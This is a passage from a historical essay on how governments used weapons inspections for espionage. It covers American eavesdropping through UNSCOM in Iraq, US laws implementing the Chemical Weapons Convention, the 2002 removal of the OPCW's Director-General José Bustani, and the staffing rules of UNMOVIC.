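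CIA officers also helped plan the inspections. Ritter told Frontline that he had worked closely with a team of CIA paramilitary specialists, led by a man he called "Moe Dobbs", and that Ekeus knew who they were. In a book, he also claimed that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims. Vest and Madsen (1999) reported in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* that the CIA did back a coup that month, but that the plotters it supported were Iraqis, most of whom Iraqi intelligence had identified in advance.

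Much of the story depends on Ritter, whose former colleagues disagreed about how far to believe him. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus in July 1997, accused him of describing meetings that never took place and an inspection he was not on. Ritter had also resigned in anger in August 1998, while the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel. But officials who disliked him confirmed the main points of his account of the scanners, an operation he had run himself. He is much less reliable on what Washington intended, because he mostly had to guess.

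### Antennas in the camera relays

While Ritter's inspectors carried their scanners, American agents ran a second eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM's chairman knew nothing about. Gellman revealed it in March 1999.

UNSCOM had been installing video cameras at Iraqi factories and research centres since 1993, and the monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built and maintained the stations. According to Gellman's sources, they were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwaves travel in a narrow beam, often from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting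 them. The operatives put some of the relay stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's network.

The antennas were of no use for disarmament. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in when Iraq's V Corps rotated its troops. American military planners were interested, and an official explained that the United States had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop working. The CIA therefore kept the operation secret from Ekeus and Butler but told Duelfer, their American deputy, so that headquarters would not interfere.

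This was covert collection, and if Duelfer knew about it and kept quiet, he also failed in his duty to UNSCOM. He did not return Gellman's calls. Ritter told Frontline that he had once reported suspicious American activity to Duelfer, who warned him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI. But the documentary aired eight weeks after Gellman's article, so it may not be independent confirmation.

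Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on classified documents that other people could not check, but the many awkward details in his account lend it some support. He names an American colonel, UNSCOM's director of operations, who clashed repeatedly with the system's secretive designer until Washington recalled him. He also reports that UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic whenever a U-2 passed overhead, and that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions too. The government's reaction also supports the account. As late as January it had denied putting covert agents on the teams, but when Gellman asked again, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denial.

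Ekeus raised the best objection, which was that Iraqi counterintelligence officers were constantly taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. Yet by the time he appeared on Frontline, he was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment". In a Swedish radio interview in July 2002, he said that the Americans had managed to place two people in UNSCOM as experts and had tried to plant listening devices, though he doubted that they had got what they wanted. *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002) reproduces a newspaper report of the interview that Iraq sent to the UN. *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (BBC News, 2002) also covered his accusation that the Americans had been looking for Saddam. His doubts about the antennas are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents had set out to deceive him. The operation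 very probably took place, but how much it picked up is unknown.

### Washington takes over

By the end of 1997 Butler was worried that Iraqi soldiers might search an inspector, find the scanner in his backpack and kill him. In March 1998 American agents, working under UNSCOM's cover, replaced the portable scanners with automatic listening devices installed in Baghdad. These sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, at Fort Meade in Maryland.

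Reports agree on the month and on the NSA's role, but on little else. Vest and Madsen noted that the *New York Times* reported that a single CIA spy did the installation, while *Time* magazine reported that several officers from the Pentagon's intelligence agency did it. Accounts of the motives also differ. American officials said that the change was for the inspectors' safety. Ritter said that the United States had bullied Britain and Israel into leaving so that it could keep the material to itself. *Time* reported another reason, that the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless.

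After the takeover, Washington decided what UNSCOM would learn. Israel had been returning complete transcripts, but the NSA sent partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see them. UNSCOM could not tell what was missing. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to Fort Meade to show them the raw material. Ritter complained that UNSCOM had not received any briefings by the time he resigned. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because of the FBI investigation and his marriage to a Russian. Both statements could be true, since Ritter would not have known what Butler was reading.

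Ritter recruited an Australian specialist in July 1998 to operate the equipment. He also said that the specialist soon told him it was collecting far more than UNSCOM needed. Nobody else has confirmed the conversation.

Ritter said that Butler had approved the arrangement. Butler denied handing control to the Americans, but in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999) he acknowledged having approved "some kinds of technical assistance" from intelligence agencies and refused others. He had heard a credible argument that somebody had added an extra circuit to the equipment, but he could not know what people had done behind his back. Most likely, then, UNSCOM agreed to the devices and the United States alone decided what to do with the recordings. That would make the 1998 operation less fully authorized than the scanners, which Ekeus had approved, but more so than the antennas, which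 he had never heard of.

### The other governments' inspectors

The United States was not the only government that used its inspectors. Butler told Scoblic that he was "perfectly aware" of non-American staff members who were leaking reports and assessments to their home governments. He refused to name the countries, but said Russia was shedding crocodile tears over American spying. Vest and Madsen say France and Russia used inspectors as spies because they wanted to do business with Iraq, but cite no source. UNSCOM officials told Crossette that somebody, apparently Russian, had warned Iraq in advance of early inspections until UNSCOM changed its procedures. According to Time, Russia also sent a senior KGB officer to join the teams.

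This evidence is thinner than the evidence against the United States. Butler was in a position to know, but he was defending himself against the charge of serving Washington, which gave him an interest in spreading the blame. Ekeus, who was perhaps less partial, said in 2002 that every permanent member of the Security Council except China had put pressure on the inspectors. If the Russian leaks did happen, they may have damaged the inspections more directly than the American eavesdropping did, because an inspection that Iraq knew about in advance was usually worthless.

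While other governments were obtaining Iraq's secrets through UNSCOM, Iraq was spying on the inspectors. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and tapped their telephones, according to *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation that argued for a tougher policy. When Ekeus went to Jordan to question Hussein Kamel, Kamel was shocked to recognise the UNSCOM interpreter as a spy he had planted himself. Former inspectors estimated that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised the Iraqis.

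### The American defence

The Clinton administration changed its account as press reports appeared. On 6 January 1999, when the first articles came out, State Department spokesman James Rubin denied that American officials and UNSCOM staff had ever gathered intelligence together to weaken Saddam's government. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that this did not rule out information collected for another purpose and then found useful. The next day, officials confirmed the eavesdropping and described any extra intelligence as a bonus. In March, White House spokesman David Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served regime change.

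Leavy's statement does not cover the hidden antennas, which according to Gellman were never meant to support UNSCOM. Even for the scanners and the NSA's devices, the statement fits poorly with what other officials were saying. Some told Lippman and Gellman that the material Washington kept was of little value in its campaign against the Iraqi government, which suggests that somebody had tried to use it. Lynch (1999), in *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult*, reported that others admitted privately that the United States had used UN information to track Saddam's movements. At the time, the administration was openly calling for Saddam's overthrow and promising military equipment to his opponents.

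The argument based on Iraq's concealment is much stronger. Iraq had lied about its biological weapons programme until July 1995, and inspectors who relied on its declarations would have missed most of what they found. The same units guarded Saddam and hid the evidence, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so nobody could have listened for one without hearing about the other. UNSCOM's mandate also entitled it to help from member states. A White House aide told Time that spying on Iraq had been "the whole purpose of UNSCOM".

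But the argument justifies only collecting the information, not keeping it from UNSCOM or using it for other purposes. It also depends on the eavesdropping having helped to disarm Iraq, and Lippman and Gellman do not mention any weapon that inspectors found because of it. Few may have been left to find. Kamel had also told his questioners that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War and kept only the designs, according to a transcript discussed in Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. The CIA called *Newsweek*'s report of this untrue. UNSCOM had good reason to distrust any Iraqi account of the weapons, so listening in was a reasonable decision in 1996, even if it was less productive than its defenders assumed. Their argument does not justify the antennas, because troop movements had nothing to do with hiding weapons.

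### The bombing of December 1998

From 16 to 19 December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. The official aims were to weaken its banned weapons programmes and reduce the threat to its neighbours. For *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, Arkin (1999) obtained the target list and discussed it with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, 35 were part of Iraq's air defences, 13 had to do with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and three were Republican Guard bases in the south. The other 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, the secret police and the units that protected Saddam.

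Arkin, a former army intelligence analyst, reported that pilots and missile crews used folders based on those UNSCOM had compiled to plan inspections of particular buildings. Ritter believed the same. He told Frontline that bombs had hit the exact places in a Tikrit barracks where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and that only his team had known those locations. Butler strongly doubted it, because the Pentagon had many sources and would not have relied on just one.

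Butler's objection is stronger against Ritter than against Arkin, who did not say that UNSCOM was the only source. American officials also conceded to *Time* that the NSA's devices had picked up details on possible bombing targets, although they said that this had helped "only moderately". *The Times* of London reported that some of the intelligence was used in the bombing, but the quotation is second-hand, from Dixon's article in a partisan Australian newspaper.

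Ten days before his article, Arkin had called it "pure fantasy" to think that radio intercepts could guide a missile to Saddam. The two positions are compatible, because Saddam could move every night but an office building stays where it is. An inspector who has walked through the building also knows which floor matters. The information most useful to the bombers therefore probably came from what UNSCOM was entitled to collect in ordinary inspections, rather than from secret eavesdropping. If so, better protection against spies would not have solved the problem by itself, because the Americans on the teams could have described the buildings from memory at their debriefings.

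If Arkin's sources were right, governments used inspection records for bombing rather than verification, and the promise of confidentiality failed by one of the tests that this history applies. A defender of the bombing could argue that it enforced the disarmament resolutions because the units that hid the weapons were legitimate targets, and the Pentagon listed 18 sites under "WMD security". That argument is less convincing for the Ba'ath party headquarters and the state television station, and the Security Council had not approved any of the strikes.

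### What ended UNSCOM

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections on 5 August 1998 and its monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It let the inspectors return in November, under threat of attack, and then obstructed them again. On 13 December, the United States and Britain ordered the bombing of Iraq, before Butler had delivered the report that officially justified it. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the first missiles landed, and Iraq refused to let the staff return.

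The first newspaper articles on the scanners' role in American spying appeared three weeks later, too late to have stopped the inspections, but they made restarting them much harder. Russia and France had been pressing since late 1997 for an end to active disarmament, and China had largely taken their side. The revelations gave all three a strong argument for replacing UNSCOM, and its defenders had to explain which parts of the spying they had known about. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In March a UN panel, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, recommended inspections at least as intrusive as before but staffed by UN employees wherever possible, a staffing reform that shaped UNMOVIC.

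People who had worked with UNSCOM disagreed about what ended it. In *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999), Ritter said the United States had ended it with the bombing. Kay thought that Iraq had undermined it but that Ritter's disclosures had effectively ended it. Butler blamed the Security Council for losing interest. The dates suggest that the main causes were Iraqi obstruction and then the bombing. UNSCOM probably would not have returned to Baghdad even if newspapers had not exposed its links to intelligence agencies, because within a month of the bombing Iraq was demanding a new leader and structure, and three permanent members of the Security Council were sympathetic. The main effect of the exposure was to determine what would replace UNSCOM.

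The spying itself may have mattered more than its exposure. Iraqi officials had called the inspectors spies since 1991, and would have done so whether or not it was true. But if they also had evidence, some of Iraq's obstruction was a response to a real threat to Saddam's life, as Coe and Vaynman's account of the palaces suggests. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the Iraqis may have suspected the eavesdropping, since they used code words on the radio. Iraq had penetrated UNSCOM so thoroughly that it could easily have known more, but how much it knew in August 1998 is uncertain.

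No outside authority was well placed to investigate. The UN's Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had "no operational oversight responsibility" for UNSCOM, his spokesman said in the UN's *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). The Security Council oversaw UNSCOM, and the United States had a veto there. In January 1999, Russia's ambassador asked the Council to investigate. Iraq was still asking the UN to open an inquiry in September 2002.

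## The United States and the OPCW, 1997 to 2002

On 24 April 1997, a year after UNSCOM's inspectors began carrying scanners around Iraq, the US Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve the CWC, which would let international inspectors into American factories. The treaty took effect five days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five "killer" ones that would have stopped the president from ratifying the treaty. In October 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which wrote several of the conditions into statute and added further restrictions.

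Most of these provisions keep American secrets from foreigners, but a few let American officials pass on information that they have only because of the treaty.

### Keeping American secrets at home

The most direct provision is section 307 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The president alone makes that judgement. The treaty gives no government such a right. Only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, taken within 12 hours and without the accused state, can stop a challenge inspection (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). American negotiators had leaned towards a limited right of refusal in 1991, and Congress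 later put a right of refusal into U.S. law.

The United States may not have needed the clause. At the workshop that Tucker's report describes, a British official said the first lesson of his government's trial inspections was that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." The clause had no direct effect on challenge inspections in these years, because no member had requested one by August 2002. Its main harm was probably the example it set. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) warned Congress that other nations might use it as an excuse to adopt similar positions.

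The same warning applied to the rule on samples. Inspectors may have samples taken at an American plant, but under the U.S. Code nobody may send them to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The concern was reasonable, since a sample can reveal how a firm makes its product. But governments that suspected an American plant would have to trust an analysis done on American soil. If another country passed the same law, samples from a suspected nerve-agent factory there could not be sent abroad for analysis.

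Congress also narrowed what Americans have to report. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts a mixture from declaration and routine inspection if it contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. If a plant's owner objects to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

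Other provisions are meant to guard against spying by inspectors. An FBI agent must accompany every team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons, which Congress exempted in 2000. The president may object to an inspector who seems to threaten the country's security or its "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. Another part of the U.S. Code requires the government's annual report to Congress to describe any "possible industrial espionage and misconduct of inspectors".

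American companies also got the remedies that the Confidentiality Annex had denied to firms in general. An American firm in the position of Marsh & Sons could sue its own government if an inspector gave away its process. Once the firm produced enough evidence to make the leak look likely, the government would have to disprove it, which makes it easier for the firm to deal with the problem of showing where a rival got a secret. Under the U.S. Code, the government can try to recover what it pays the firm by imposing sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign firm that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that encouraged it faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president may waive these. The United States can also bar the inspector from entering the country, along with the inspector's spouse and young children.

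Congress allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over inspectors who acted "at the direction or the behest" of their home country. It evidently expected some inspectors to take such directions, although the treaty forbids it.

The harshest penalty falls on the OPCW. Under a condition set by the U.S. Senate (1997), which protects only American firms, if an OPCW employee wilfully leaks a firm's secrets and the firm loses money, the president has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. Otherwise, the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution until the Director-General waives immunity or the firm is satisfied. The United States was paying 22% of the budget in 2002, so withholding half would have cost the OPCW 11% of its regular funding.

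The sample rule and the penalty for leaks seem to have been added late. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a hearing record from the same month, lists 23 draft conditions, and neither provision is among them.

### Passing on what the treaty brings in

When an American company files a declaration, U.S. law protects its confidential business information well from the public. Nobody can obtain the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for five years. The same section of the U.S. Code contains exceptions, which concern governments.

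The first is unavoidable because the United States must send information to the OPCW and to other members to comply with the treaty. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still contains rules for doing so. Congressional committees may also obtain the information if their chairman or senior minority member asks in writing.

Federal agencies may receive a firm's data to enforce the Act "or any other law". Another rule bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency from accompanying inspectors, presumably because Congress wanted to assure firms that a weapons inspection would not turn into a pollution inspection. But the environmental agency may still receive the firm's data afterwards if it has a case to pursue.

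The broadest exception covers any information that the government "determines is in the national interest to disclose". The company normally gets 30 days' notice and can demand a hearing, but it cannot veto the disclosure. The government can skip the notice if giving it would conflict with national security or law enforcement. In June 1999 President Clinton gave the decision to the State Department, in coordination with other departments, including Defense and Commerce. The Act does not define the national interest or limit who may receive the information.

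Read literally, this clause would let the government disclose another country's declaration for an unrelated American purpose, even though doing so would violate the Confidentiality Annex. The clause covers "any information" reported to the government under the Act or the treaty, and the OPCW sends other countries' declarations to Washington under the treaty. The rules on notice suggest, however, that Congress was thinking of American companies.

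The U.S. Senate described the role of intelligence agencies more clearly than the annex did. It required the Director of Central Intelligence to report every year on chemical weapons around the world, including "an assessment by the intelligence community of the national aggregate data" that each country gives the OPCW. The Director also had to explain in the report how American spying and the treaty's verification were "being marshaled together".

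This disclosure is permitted. The data are national totals, which reveal less than a declaration about a single plant, and the agencies are supposed to use them to judge compliance. But the analysts belong to the same group of agencies as the NSA, whose devices in Baghdad picked up details of possible bombing targets a year later.

Senators were much more careful with the intelligence that the United States gives the OPCW, and assumed that it might leak. Before sharing any, officials must remove anything that could reveal its source, get approval from the various intelligence agencies, and conclude that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage". The president must report any leak to Congress within 15 days.

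### The missing industry declarations

For its first few years in the treaty, the United States told the OPCW very little about its chemical industry. In the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who was the first Director-General, said the US industry declaration was three years late. In *The evisceration of a disarmament body* (2007), Bob Rigg, a New Zealander and former OPCW editor, remembered a delay of two years. Bustani's figure is more likely, because Clinton was still ordering the Commerce Department to issue the reporting rules 26 months after the treaty took effect.

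The United States was late in declaring its chemical industry partly because the government needed a law to make companies report, and Congress took 18 months to pass one. In the meantime, the United States was entitled as a member to see other countries' declarations, but inspectors could not begin visiting American chemical plants until it had submitted its own.

According to Rigg, this soon caused a crisis, with other governments asking why they should meet their obligations if the country with the world's largest chemical industry was ignoring its own. Rigg is the only witness cited here for this reaction, but he was working at headquarters at the time, and Bustani's later insistence on equal treatment suggests that the grievance was real.

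The inspections caused new quarrels once they started. The United States faced many in 2001 because the OPCW was catching up. Washington accused Bustani of threatening punitive visits to industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him about money and verification. He replied that he could not pick sites alone, since every inspection plan needed four signatures, including those of his deputy and two directors. He added that the OPCW had reduced the number of American inspections planned for that year so that American officials could cope.

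### Americans on the staff

Rigg joined the OPCW's preparatory staff in late 1993 and resigned in 2002 in protest at Bustani's removal. Five years later, saying he was breaking a taboo, he wrote that national intelligence agencies played "an unrecognised but important role" in the organisation's work despite the Confidentiality Annex, and that many OPCW staff had intelligence backgrounds. In his account, some Americans on the staff and in the US delegation took the lead in collecting information from people, and other countries with large chemical industries also collected it.

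He wrote that every director of administration had been American, and that the post gave its holder considerable influence over recruitment, budgets and the flow of information inside the organisation. He also wrote that the US delegation was always socialising with important employees and "patiently and resourcefully facilitating indiscretions" about everything from hiring to inspections.

Rigg does not separate what he saw from what he concluded. After nine years at the OPCW, he would have known who held the senior posts and which diplomats were friendly with which colleagues, and he could have learned where many of them had worked before. But as a New Zealander and an editor, he was unlikely to be present at private conversations between American inspectors and American diplomats, and he describes none. He also doesn't name a leaked document or a plant whose secrets got out. His claim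 that the socialising served to collect intelligence is therefore mostly an inference, though perhaps a well-informed one.

Rigg's account of private meetings in 2002 has the same weakness, because he does not explain how he knew what happened in them. He wrote that the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, summoned US nationals on the staff to rally Bustani's opponents and intimidate his supporters, who knew that their contracts depended on the delegation's backing. An American colleague may have told Rigg about the meetings.

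He tells only one first-hand story about espionage. The OPCW had asked him to summarise a Dutch recording in English, and on it he heard Ruud Lubbers, the outgoing Dutch prime minister, say that "the most promising opportunities for international espionage lie with international organisations". This is good evidence of what Lubbers thought, but it does not show that anyone was spying on the OPCW.

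Rigg was also an angry witness, so his claims need support from someone else. He called the American administrators "hacks" and the Senate's conditions "killing amendments", although the Senate had dropped the five conditions that would have blocked ratification.

Bustani supplied some of it five years before Rigg's article. Answering the American charge of financial mismanagement, he pointed out that the chief financial and administrative officers had been Americans nominated by their own government since 1993. He added that an American headed the branch that verified industry, and that his own deputy and the Director of Verification had always come from the Western group of countries. Bustani had no reason to invent this, and every member could check it.

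But Bustani told members that these officials had applied the treaty even-handedly, "which is a tribute to their integrity". This is the closest thing to a denial of Rigg's charge, and it comes from a man the United States was trying to dismiss. It is not decisive, because Bustani was defending his organisation against an accusation of bias and could hardly have said that its staff were working for Washington. The American government's case against him in 2002 dealt with his management and did not cover what Americans on the staff told the US delegation.

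Under the rules Bustani described, an American director of administration could influence recruitment, as Rigg wrote, but could not decide alone who became an inspector. The director shared responsibility for junior contracts with the Deputy Director-General. The Director-General handled professional posts, and a board chaired by the deputy recommended renewals.

Bustani told the French newspaper *Le Monde* in 2002 that John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, had wanted him to hire certain Americans and overlook some inspection results from the United States, and that he had refused. The Associated Press repeated the claim in 2005 but could not get a comment from Bolton.

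One of the Senate's conditions gives Rigg some support. It lets the government leave out of its reports to the intelligence committees any intelligence that goes only to "appropriately cleared United States Government personnel serving with the Organization". So in 1997 senators expected some people at the OPCW to hold American security clearances and receive American intelligence. They may have been thinking of experts on the OPCW's advisory boards, since the resolution counts those boards as part of the organisation. The exemption also covers only intelligence going into the OPCW, and is no evidence that any information came out. But an employee who gets secret briefings from Washington has a relationship with the US government that other member states cannot see.

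Much of this has an innocent explanation, which also applied to UNSCOM, because most experts on chemical weapons come from defence establishments. Rigg himself wrote that many of his colleagues had helped to develop chemical weapons during the Cold War, and that some were sincerely committed to abolishing them while others just needed a well-paid job. A career in military intelligence also helps inspectors spot false declarations.

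An unresolved tax problem also makes it less likely that the United States was deliberately trying to fill the OPCW with informants. In 2002 Bustani reported that some Americans were leaving because their government had failed to sort out the tax on their provident fund, which the OPCW provided instead of a pension. If the government had depended on these people for intelligence, it would probably have solved the problem.

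The treaty bars OPCW employees from taking instructions from governments, but not from having worked for one or having dinner with a diplomat. Complaining to that diplomat about the budget does not break that ban, but describing what an inspector saw at an Indian factory breaches confidentiality, even if the diplomat never asked. According to Rigg, the Americans were mostly curious about the OPCW's own plans, which the US government wanted to influence. Only the indiscretions about inspections would have threatened other states' secrets, and he gives no example of one.

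### The removal of José Bustani

In May 2000, a year early, the members re-elected Bustani by acclamation for a term that would last until 2005. In February 2001 the new American secretary of state, Colin Powell, praised the OPCW's achievements in a letter to him. By January 2002 American diplomats were asking Brazil to recall him. Brazil refused, saying he did not work for it. The Americans approached him directly on 28 February, and he refused to resign. In March they brought a motion of no confidence in him to the 41-member Executive Council. It failed, winning only 17 votes according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

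The United States then called a special session of all the members, the first in the OPCW's history. On 22 April 2002 they voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002).

The motion to remove Bustani needed two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions did not count as votes. It passed with 87% of the 55 votes cast, although its 48 supporters made up only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted against it, it would have failed. Three weeks earlier, Bustani had warned foreign ministers that an abstention would help to remove him.

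American officials accused Bustani, the Director-General, of mismanaging the OPCW's money, demoralising its staff and taking "ill-considered initiatives". The organisation was carrying out only 55% of the inspections it had planned for the year. One official told Brugger that the final straw was Bustani's attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. Mahley told the special session that Bustani had shown disdain for the Executive Council and had not given it clear financial information during the previous year's crisis.

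Bustani blamed the crisis on members who had set the budget too low and paid late. The United States itself owed €1.6 million. He noted that auditors had never reported mismanagement.

Outside experts disagreed about him. Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian disarmament group, reviewed about thirty American complaints and found no legal grounds for dismissal. He traced about a quarter of them to the shortage of money, for which he largely blamed the United States. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a British research centre on verification, thought the American campaign was clumsy but agreed that the OPCW's management and transparency "leave a lot to be desired". The complaints about management probably had some basis, but they do not explain why the United States was in a hurry to remove him.

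Bustani said he was ousted because of Iraq. In the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, published after the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, he recalled that in late 2001 Iraq and Libya had shown interest in joining the treaty. Inspectors were planning to visit Iraq in late January 2002. He argued that they would have found no chemical weapons, which would have destroyed the American case for an invasion.

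Bolton dismissed this and told the newspaper that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded". But Bustani had made it by 29 March 2002, a year before the invasion, when a State Department official ridiculed him to Reuters for claiming that the United States wanted to remove him because of its plans to invade Iraq. The United States also complained in its paper on Bustani that he was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq. Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's top deputies, told the Associated Press that the Iraqi initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go".

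Bohlen and another former official, Ralph Earle, also said that the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, and Earle recalled real unhappiness with how the OPCW was run. Iraq was very probably one reason for removing him, and perhaps the decisive one for Bolton. It is less certain that Washington feared an honest finding of no weapons. Officials who believed that Iraq was hiding weapons would also have wanted to stop the OPCW, because they would have expected Iraq to fool it.

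The evidence that the OPCW's funding was threatened is stronger than the evidence for the motive. Bustani wrote to foreign ministers that the United States had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit, and diplomats later recalled a warning that Japan and others might also stop paying. The United States and Japan together covered almost half the budget. Bustani said the British ambassador had told him of instructions from London to vote with Washington. Brazilian newspapers reported that the United States had offered to pay some members' debts in return for their votes, but the State Department denied making such an offer.

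Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful and that the accusations against him had been "extremely vague". It held that letting members dismiss the head of an organisation at their own discretion would make its officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The tribunal awarded him his unpaid salary and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already replaced him.

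Bustani also claimed later that listening devices had been found in his office. This is his own testimony, and it would not by itself show who put them there. He did not mention any devices in his letters to governments or his long written rebuttal of April 2002, when the discovery would have helped his case. He may have learned of them afterwards, or decided that an accusation he could not prove would do him more harm than good.

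### The Director-General as guardian

The dispute matters here because the Director-General is the person mainly responsible for protecting every member's confidential information, and a government that wants information it is not entitled to will eventually have to ask the Director-General for it. The dispute itself was not about confidentiality, and there is no evidence that anyone obtained a protected file because of it.

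In his speech to the special session, Bustani said that soon after his election in 1997 a member state had tried to force him to hand over copies of "each and every inspection report". The rules did not entitle the state to them, and he said the attempt failed. If his account is true, the reports stayed confidential because an official refused to hand them over. He did not name the state, and no other witness has confirmed the account, but he was speaking to delegates from 113 governments, presumably including the one he was accusing, which would have known whether it was true.

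Two months into his first term, Bustani dismissed an employee over a violation of confidentiality procedures. The employee won an appeal to the same tribunal that later ruled for Bustani. Bustani maintained that the dismissal was justified and that the OPCW had lost on procedure. This was the most expensive of the six staff cases that the organisation lost under him, which together cost $408,936. It showed his successors that acting against a suspected leaker could be expensive even when they felt sure of the facts.

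After April 2002 they also knew that they could lose their own jobs if they displeased a large contributor. Bustani predicted that the next Director-General would be "a hostage" to the United States and its supporters. Rigg thought this had come true and called Pfirter compliant. But his examples concern staff contracts and the choice of plants to inspect, and he does not accuse Pfirter of giving anyone protected information.

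Members need some way to remove a bad Director-General, including one who leaks. The treaty did not provide a removal procedure, so in 2002 the members used their ordinary voting rules and did not have to prove misconduct. The tribunal's ruling supplied a standard only after the vote, and the damages were trivial for a government that paid more than a fifth of the budget. A rule requiring specific charges and an independent inquiry before any vote would have protected the post better. Bustani had asked for an inquiry, but the United States had rejected the request.

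The vote most clearly damaged members' trust in the OPCW. Afterwards, Iran's government complained that members had lost "confidence in the independence of the Director-General". Iran had its own reasons for saying so, since Washington was accusing it of violating the treaty, and it went on accepting the OPCW's inspections. But Iran was also the sort of member that most needed to believe a neutral Director-General was protecting its files, because the United States, which had just removed one, was the government it least wanted to read them.

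## New rules for Iraq and the fight over its weapons declaration, 1999 to 2003

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, on 17 December 1999, a year after the bombing of Iraq. Eleven members voted for the change and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). UNMOVIC's first chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had previously run the IAEA. In remarks published in 2000 by International Information Programs, an American government service, he said the IAEA's inspections had caused less friction than UNSCOM's partly because IAEA inspectors were long-term international employees.

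### Inspectors on the UN payroll

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants. The UN Charter forbids international civil servants to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Blix's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) circulated in April, added that the UN would pay the staff. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by a government only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Former UNSCOM inspectors had to compete for the new jobs, and about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left.

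These rules were a response to UNSCOM's system of loans, under which inspectors went home after a few weeks to ministries that debriefed them. But UNMOVIC also kept a list of outside specialists it could call up for particular inspections. They received UN training and a UN contract, then returned to their usual jobs, which for a warhead expert probably meant a defence ministry or a weapons laboratory. The expert panel that proposed many of the reforms in March 1999 told the UN Security Council that all employees should sign an "enforceable" agreement, and that this would require full cooperation from governments, the same ones that might want to debrief those employees.

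Blix's plan also stated that "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only". Governments could send UNMOVIC tips, but it would give them nothing in return. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) connected this rule to the spying allegations against UNSCOM. The rule would have barred Ritter from sharing photographs with Israel. Only Blix or a single official could receive tips, and that official could share sensitive ones only with people Blix chose. These restrictions would also have barred the CIA from confiding in the deputy but not the chairman, as it had done over the hidden antennas.

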